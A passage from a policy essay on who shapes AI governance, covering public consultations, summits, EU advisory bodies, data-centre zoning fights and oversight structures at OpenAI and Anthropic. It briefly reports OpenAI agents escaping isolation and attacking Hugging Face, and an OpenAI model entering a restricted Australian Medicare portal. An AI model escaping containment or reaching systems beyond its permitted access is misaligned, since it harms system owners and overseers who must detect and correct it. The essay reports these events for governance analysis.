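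| Dates | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510, of which the government published 447 | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| From companies | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| From academic and research bodies | 15% | 58% | 8% |
| From non-profits | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| What the government did next | Published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures | Said that the comments had improved the plan, without marking any changes | Said that it had listened, without showing how the comments affected its report |

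Individuals wrote three-quarters of the American comments but had no visible influence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency in charge, asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. On 21 March, six days before comments closed, its head said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns".

Many anonymous commenters wanted open models to remain available. The agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting them for the time being, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether these comments helped. Courts expect American agencies to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules, but this agency was writing a report, so it had no such duty.

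Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its draft AI plan. Its science ministry did not attach the draft to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry later told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. The final plan, published six days after the consultation closed, had the same structure and content as the draft.

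Australia did much better. It invited written comments and also held eleven round tables and an online town hall, which drew 549 participants in all. In its published response, the government promised a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, and the group worked until September 2024. Public interest may have been unusually high because a royal commission was reporting on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

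Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless give all three governments the same rating on their version of the public participation scale, concluding that each informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but was not responsive. This rating is too harsh on Australia and too generous to the other two, because only Australia came close to giving the answer that the original scale's Consult level requires.

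They also criticise the governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations. One per cent of Australians is more than 250,000 people, which is an unrealistic target for a discussion paper on AI. A fairer test would be whether officials received arguments that were new to them and answered those arguments.

### State advisory committees

Committees can study AI for much longer than a hearing lasts. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up AI committees, 18 of which had published reports. Industry and government were heavily involved in the committees' work, while labour organisations and community groups appeared less often. New Jersey's committee wrote that the state should prioritise underserved communities, but of the 35 outside contributors to its report, 19 came from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic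 groups.

The reports mentioned some of the critics' concerns far more often than others. Half mentioned that AI systems can work less well for some groups of people, as Buolamwini and Gebru had shown with face-analysis programs. None mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison. Only 16% of the reports mentioned the concentration of power, compared with 41% of the research documents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the research documents were about classifying AI's risks. Most of the reports also date from 2023 and 2024, well before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

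Some members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, a state advisory body, have described gaps in whose views it hears. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members. One said the big gap was "the average North Carolinian". Another pointed out that the council had no activists, no young people and nobody from communities that might oppose data centres. A third member said they heard more from companies selling AI than from constituents. Nine people cannot speak for the whole council, but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

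Gaikwad and colleagues use the term "standing gap" for the difference between the people a policy mentions and the people who helped make it. They also ask what the people mentioned can do once the policy exists. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify anyone their AI systems may affect, but the same policy states that it creates no enforceable right. Someone who loses a state benefit can still appeal in the ordinary way, but she is unlikely to question AI's part in the decision if nobody tells her about it.

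### From Bletchley to Delhi

The host government has usually decided who takes part in international AI summits, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) explains. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government promised places for a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil-society representatives who had "already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, expected about 100 people, split roughly evenly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

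The UK government's official list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 companies and industry groups. It includes the Future of Life Institute and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, so people worried about extinction and people worried about present harm were both represented. It includes no trade union. Choosing people who had already thought about AI kept the discussion expert but excluded most organisations whose members would simply have to live with the results.

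| Summit | Who could attend | Access for civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 people, by invitation | Mostly research institutes and specialist groups |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Invited governments, companies and organisations | Some of the groups from Bletchley |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people, by invitation | A role in working groups, but restricted access to the main summit |
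| Delhi, February 2026 | Open to the public, with 600,000 recorded participants | Official sessions and side events, but no entry on the day of the prime minister's speech |

Attendance did not grow at every summit. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that Seoul used the same invitation list as Bletchley. But the official participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) omits Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, which were all on the Bletchley list.

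The Delhi summit was the first of the global AI summits that people could attend without an invitation, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Its dates were a problem for some people because they coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Travel costs kept others away, although one project paid for four dozen academic and civil-society experts to attend, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

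Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe many sessions run by civil society at the AI Impact Summit, including their own for more than 400 people, but say these had little connection to the government talks. Civil-society groups could not come in when heads of state and company executives gathered for the prime minister's speech. This account partly supports the complaint in Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start", though the complaint is too sweeping as a description of the whole event.

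Critics also have trouble following up on what they hear at a summit. The summits have no permanent secretariat, no procedure for checking whether governments keep their promises, and no settled way for outsiders to contribute to the final text. Even wording that outsiders welcome may achieve little. More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused because it mentioned "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China and the United States both signed the Delhi declaration, but its commitments are voluntary.

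Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its environment minister, Albert Rösti, announced the dates in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that he made that call on behalf of about forty countries. As host, the Swiss government can decide whether to admit civil-society groups to the main meetings.

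### Drafting the European code

The European Union gave outsiders a more regular part in writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the companies that make these models, and the code explains how to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they are obeying the law.

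The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI to interested organisations and experts, and nearly 1,000 participants joined. They discussed successive drafts in four working groups from September 2024. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment on how companies should assess and reduce risks, but the AI Act had already set the companies' duties.

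Model developers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs had good reason to ask developers which tests were feasible. But the code was voluntary and needed the companies' signatures, which gave them leverage that consumer groups lacked. After the Commission published the final version in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

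### Expert panels and their rules

The AI Act also created two permanent advisory bodies, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel. Their founding rules treat conflicts of interest quite differently.

| Body | Who appoints it | Members | Rule on interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 experts in AI | Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, and must declare their interests publicly |
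| EU advisory forum | European Commission | Industry, small firms, civil society and academia, plus five permanent seats for EU agencies and standards bodies | Companies may sit on it, but commercial and non-commercial interests must be in balance |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, with at most two of any nationality or affiliation | Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve |

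The EU's scientific panel has the strictest membership rules and the most direct influence. It can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Company employees cannot be members, but neither can most affected people, because members need scientific or technical expertise in AI. Those people would have to seek a place on the advisory forum, which gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI board requests them.

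The UN panel can draw on scientists who work for AI companies and know the newest systems, but readers have to rely on disclosure to judge whether a member's employer has affected her views. The panel's annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel can describe a danger but cannot recommend a ban. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Governments discuss the report at the Global Dialogue, but they do not have to reply to it.

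### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies use random selection to reach people who would never apply to join an expert panel. During the week of the Bletchley summit, the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven randomly chosen members of the public as the People's Panel on AI. They followed public events alongside the summit and wrote recommendations, but they had no part in the summit.

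Belgium organised a larger panel in 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends between February and April and drew up advice on how the EU should handle AI. The European Parliament had already approved the AI Act in March, so the panel finished too late to affect the EU's main AI law.

Neither group had a formal role in lawmaking. Like the earlier nanotechnology panels, both depended on officials choosing to use their advice. Assemblies can do more when politicians commit in advance. Ireland's parliament asked a citizens' assembly to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion and set up a committee to examine its recommendations. A referendum removed the ban in 2018. An assembly on AI would need a similar commitment and a law that was still open to change.

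### Local power over data centres

Residents have much more power over the buildings that house AI. American cities and counties control land use, so developers of large data centres often need elected officials to vote for their projects. Residents can usually speak at a public hearing, and they can vote the officials out at the next election.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a huge data centre linked to Amazon. Residents objected to its demand for water and electricity in a desert city, and to the secrecy around it, because local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that would use far less water. This addressed the objection about water, but by refusing annexation the council had given up the chance to set conditions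 on the rest of the project.

Four months later the council of Chandler, near Phoenix, unanimously rejected another data centre. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who supported the project, had warned the city that federal rules might soon remove its power to make such decisions.

Courts can strengthen or weaken local decisions. In Prince William County, Virginia, a judge cancelled the rezoning for an enormous group of data centres in August 2025 because the county had not given residents proper notice of the hearing. The next month, officials in rural Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled, and the project went ahead with conditions.

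A local government that refused a data centre because it feared superintelligence would probably do even worse in court, since zoning law governs land use. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 set conditions for experiments inside laboratories, but a zoning board can generally control only things like a data centre's height, noise and location. Opponents who worry about AI itself therefore have an incentive to talk about wells and power lines instead.

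Many residents do worry about noise, water and electricity bills, and local procedures suit these concerns well because residents can ask for quieter fans, a different water source or a guarantee that their bills will not rise. Technical knowledge still helps. One member of North Carolina's council told Gaikwad and colleagues that making companies report how many tokens they process (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) would reveal little about environmental harm unless they also reported their source of energy. Another member imagined residents accepting a data centre in return for a tenth of its tokens, which would give them a share of its output but no say in which models the company trained there.

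If enough places refuse data centers, companies may run short of sites with enough electricity, which could slow AI development. But when only one town refuses, the company usually builds in another. Tucson residents could vote out a council that ignored their concerns about water, but they had no local official to ask about whether anyone should train the next AI model.

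## Who is heard inside AI companies

Companies decide how to train AI models and whether to release them. A few outsiders have formal roles at these companies as foundation directors, trustees, advisers or testers. These outsiders' influence depends on who appoints them, who can remove them, what they see and whether they can stop a release.

| Channel | Who appoints them | What they see | Can they stop a release? | Who can remove them |
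|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation board and its safety committee | The foundation board chooses its own members | The committee's chair may attend every company board meeting and gets the same papers as the directors | Yes | The foundation board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Notice of major changes to the company | Only through the directors it elects | The other trustees, who vote on who serves next when a one-year term ends |
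| Advisory councils | The company | Whatever the company shows them | No | The company |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Unreleased models, by agreement with each company | No | Ministers can redirect the institute, and a company can end its access |

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity and later ran its business through a subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also serve a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

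The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

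Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and policy staff from two non-profits. He said nobody had pushed back. The campaigner Robert Weissman had complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that complaint, but outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed or why.

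*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee does not normally make this decision, and it has to learn of a problem before it can intervene.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed how hard that can be. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes, and found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. Part-time directors who rely on the company for information are unlikely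 to notice problems that the company has missed.

Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. Because of this overlap, Delaware's attorney general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the foundation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI appears to have met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to the foundation's board. He can observe the company's board but cannot vote on it.

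Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Few company directors are so critical of their own industry, but Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher and so a dissenting insider. The memorandum reserves no seat for a lay member.

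Formal powers may also give directors little protection. In November 2023 the charity's board fired Altman. He returned within days, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees and investors had undone a decision that the board had the right to make. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could block a dangerous model.

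### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

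Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who directs a programme on AI at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Users, employees and people harmed by AI have no say in who becomes a trustee.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its four board seats after the listing, but the voting for the other three changed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that ordinary shareholders previously elected two of those directors and a class of investors elected the third. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders now jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of these three directors.

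People who buy Anthropic's shares therefore cannot outvote the founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, these shareholders have influence only if most of the founders fail to agree, in which case the founders' share follows the public vote. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

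The trust is thus well protected from investors but less so from people inside Anthropic. For one of the trust's four board seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or its removal of a director without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. The trust has a majority of only one, so this seat could decide who controls the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic could put her there because stock-exchange rules don't require companies controlled by one holder to have an independent committee.

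Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In the charter that applied before the listing, loops had found no way for other shareholders to overrule it without its consent. However, the agreement that governs the trust is secret and may contain such a way. In 2023 Anthropic said that very large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and that only the company and certain long-term shareholders could enforce its terms (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

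The trust has no direct vote on releases. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but Anthropic describes the trust's voting power as the power to elect and remove directors. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that management leave decisions about dangerous models to the board. Trustees who objected to a release might have to replace directors first, and by then the model could already be in use. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) suggests that investors ask whether anyone would still have the authority to pause a release if the company missed a revenue target.

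Some legal scholars worry instead that independent guardians can have too much power, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk" (Fortune, 2026). When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars warn that such guardians can harm both investors and the mission. This is a good reason to let someone outside the trust remove a bad trustee, but employees with valuable shares in the company are a poor choice for that role.

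### Advisers and testers

Advisory councils have much less power, and the company that creates one can ignore or abolish it. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after more than 2,000 employees objected to one of the members. OpenAI set up a council of eight experts on well-being in October 2025 but said the company remained responsible for its own decisions. Both councils could only give advice, like Harvard's committee on the SCoPEx balloon experiment.

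Advisers have most influence when they are willing to resign. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones to protect schools. Most of its AI ethics board had recently voted against even a small trial with police. Axon paused the plan amid the criticism, but nine of the board's twelve members resigned anyway. Advisers can resign only once, however, and the company then chooses their replacements.

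Outside testers know much more about the models. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased safeguards and versions of its models that would not refuse harmful requests. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them, a more detailed answer than most outside critics get.

However, ministers choose the questions the institute works on. When the government dropped the name AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone worried about discrimination by AI systems therefore could not rely on these tests.

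Companies can also reduce the testers' role. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to working with outside testers. But in the narrower framework it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input", according to Not For Private Gain. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company is willing to have evaluators embedded in it but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

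Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published its technical report the same day, so the public had two accounts of the incident.

### Public input on how models behave

Companies also write rules about what their models should value and which requests to refuse. Practitioners have no special authority on many of these questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It showed less social bias than a comparison model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as good at language and mathematics. The company later gave its Claude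 3 models one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views. In August 2025 it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people, whose opinions it compared with its published rules for model behaviour. It then explained which changes it would make and which it had rejected. That was more of an answer than the British nanotechnology jurors got, though OpenAI still made the final decisions.

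In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, and that it would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions. The announcement did not mention another public vote. Philosophers and theologians can improve the document's reasoning, but those Anthropic chooses represent only themselves.

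Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, before using it to train any models. A revised version should guide its models from 2027, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Outsiders can therefore object before the rules take effect, though publishing a draft does not by itself commit Microsoft to answering them.

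### Employees who report a danger

Much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from people who work there. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to accept a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the clause.

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from punishing some employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers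 must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers the same danger has to rely on more general laws, such as California's protections for employees who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also does not protect contractors, outside testers or employees who go to a newspaper.

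SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large developer violates its published safety framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI left several commitments from its Preparedness Framework out of the framework it wrote for SB 53, including one to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities.

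### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

If the OpenAI Foundation neglected its mission, most members of the public could not sue, because state attorneys general are mainly responsible for supervising charities. As in environmental cases, concern about the problem is not enough to give someone legal standing. Elon Musk had a better claim because he had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars. He argued that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations, and his lawsuit went to trial in 2026. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May, according to Fortune.

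Musk also owned a rival AI company, so he was not an impartial defender of OpenAI's mission. But his lawsuit forced people to testify under oath. Former directors said Altman had misled them, and Kolter described the delayed releases.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence on the outcome. They reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result inherently contrary to the charity's mission but much better than OpenAI's original plan. The campaigners had publicly urged both officials to intervene but took no part in the negotiations.

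California's attorney general now has continuing access to OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or control. His office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change. Voters can remove the attorney general but not Kolter or Christiano, though they have to trust him to use information they will mostly never see. The memorandum applies only to its parties, so critics who think OpenAI has broken it must persuade him to act.

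### The subpoenas

While the restructuring was under review, OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit to demand documents from some of its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, including Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that now helps run Not For Private Gain. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting in the state legislature.

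Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several organisations began opposing the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were working with him. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Kwon thought it reasonable to ask why. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding, since a rival can secretly pay campaigners. That reason applies less well to its demand for messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's claims. Even a group that successfully resists a subpoena can spend money on lawyers and lose staff time, and other small groups may keep quiet as a result. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he might be risking his career.

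### A breach in Australia

People cannot object to something a company has not told them about. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

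OpenAI and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disagree about what the model did. OpenAI says the model was researching healthcare costs and reached only aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the two accounts. Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

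The breach may therefore have done little direct harm, but Services Australia could not know that. For twelve weeks it had no reason to look for damage, fix the security gap or warn anyone. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government announced the breach two weeks after hearing of it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays within the government.

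SB 53 would probably not have helped. It requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also would not have protected an OpenAI employee who warned Services Australia directly, because it protects disclosures only to listed recipients, none of which is a foreign agency.

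### Confidentiality and speed

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A full description of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same before anyone fixes the flaw. Detailed results from tests on biological weapons can be dangerous to publish, and competitors would like to know how a model was trained. Companies also argue that if they waited for outsiders to approve every release, less careful rivals would overtake them.

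These are stronger arguments against publishing information than against showing it to a few people who must keep it confidential. Kolter can read the company board's papers, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models, without either revealing trade secrets to competitors. The argument about speed is also stronger against a public consultation before each release than against a committee that can ask for more time when something looks wrong.

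Neither argument justifies leaving the owner of a breached system uninformed. OpenAI may have needed time to discover the breach and work out what its model had done, but it could have sent a short warning once it knew which system was involved and investigated the rest later. Security researchers already warn privately before they publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, privately tells the maker as soon as it finds a flaw and normally allows 90 days for a repair before publishing the details.

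## How far the four precedents apply to AI

Writers on AI policy have drawn lessons from recombinant DNA, medicine, nanotechnology and geoengineering, usually because these fields resemble AI in some way. The lessons apply only if AI also has whatever made the earlier arrangement effective, such as a public funder, a fixed site or a limit that anyone could check.

### An "Asilomar for AI"

The 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause reminded people of the one Paul Berg's committee published in 1974. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) called the earlier letter a first in the history of science that had now "happened again". The argument for an "Asilomar for AI" is roughly that the people who build a technology see its dangers first, and that in 1975 such people agreed on rules that protected the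 public and let research continue. On this argument, AI researchers, who also see dangers in their work, should meet, agree on rules and keep to them.

It is hard to know how well the 1975 rules protected the public. Grace studied the conference to find lessons for people worried about AI, and concluded that the dangers had turned out to be almost non-existent. The rules therefore never faced a real test, and the weakened bacteria proved hardier than scientists had believed. She imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and new procedures that halve the chance of an escape. The procedures would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroyed civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

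Grace also found two contrasts with AI that have since faded. Eminent biologists led the 1975 effort, but AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk when she wrote in 2015. The biologists were also addressing experiments they were ready to do, while people worried about AI were preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano now lead the warnings, and Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

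Even with this closer resemblance, self-regulation might not work for AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six historical cases that seem somewhat similar to AI. Self-governance seemed more likely when the field was small, the risks were salient, governments looked ready to step in, and gatekeepers such as journals supported it. AI now meets some of these conditions. For example, few companies can train the most powerful models. But AI has no gatekeeper like NIH, whose 1976 guidelines turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for funding.

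Some of Asilomar's organisers came to doubt its model. Blue and Hogan describe a follow-up meeting in 2000, organised by Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had attended in 1975, and joined by many of the original organisers. The participants agreed that the model no longer suited new technologies, because opinions had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Blue and Hogan also point out that the biologists paused their research before writing rules. The order was reversed in AI, where the principles came in 2017 and the call for a pause in 2023.

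In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* (2023), Jack Stilgoe objects that the researchers at Asilomar set the agenda for their own regulation. He thinks the 2017 AI meeting was more inclusive but repeated some of the same mistakes. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats self-policing as never enough and Asilomar as a small part of a longer process, in which residents and officials from Princeton to San Diego also debated local rules.

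The chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* replies that self-governance is central to how technologies develop, and that people who overlook it lose useful tools for reducing existential risk. Both sides can be right, because AI researchers can refuse dangerous work on their own but have no special claim to decide when everyone should resume it.

### A Warnock committee for AI

Verity Harding, who used to lead policy at the AI company DeepMind, prefers a model that gives outsiders a larger role. In *AI Needs You* (2024), she draws lessons from the space race, IVF and the internet. On IVF, she points out that Mary Warnock's committee produced a clear limit on embryo research despite the hostile politics of 1980s Britain, and that this limit later became law. Harding argues that AI also raises moral questions its developers cannot settle alone, so a similarly broad inquiry could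 help set limits for it.

A speaker in the House of Lords made the same comparison in January 2026, crediting the committee with settling public opinion on what scientists ought to do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). That is too generous, since three of the committee's members opposed all embryo research and MPs voted heavily for a ban the following year.

The speaker also mentioned that scientists at the time could keep human embryos alive for only a couple of days, so a 14-day limit stopped almost nothing that anyone was doing. This weakens the comparison, because a limit on existing AI systems would cost companies money immediately. Warnock is a better precedent for systems that nobody has built yet, such as superintelligence, because a government could set a limit before anyone was ready to cross it.

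A limit for AI would also be harder to define. The fourteenth day of an embryo's development marks the same stage now as in 1984. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and officials would have to keep revising the number.

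Britain could also enforce its limit by licensing every laboratory in the country, whereas most leading AI companies are based outside Britain. Harding cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as evidence that rivals can agree on rules. Aylett, in *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, a review for the Morning Star, finds the book useful but politically blind. She points out that only two fairly stable powers could reach space in the 1960s.

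### Residents as judges

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, revisits the hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in his essay "Recombining Representation." It appeared in 2026 in an issue of the journal *Science* marking 250 years of American science. Rice University says the questions the hearings raised about who has standing to shape a powerful technology recur in today's debates over AI. Campos himself says, more modestly, that technologies change but people weigh their prospects and risks in familiar ways.

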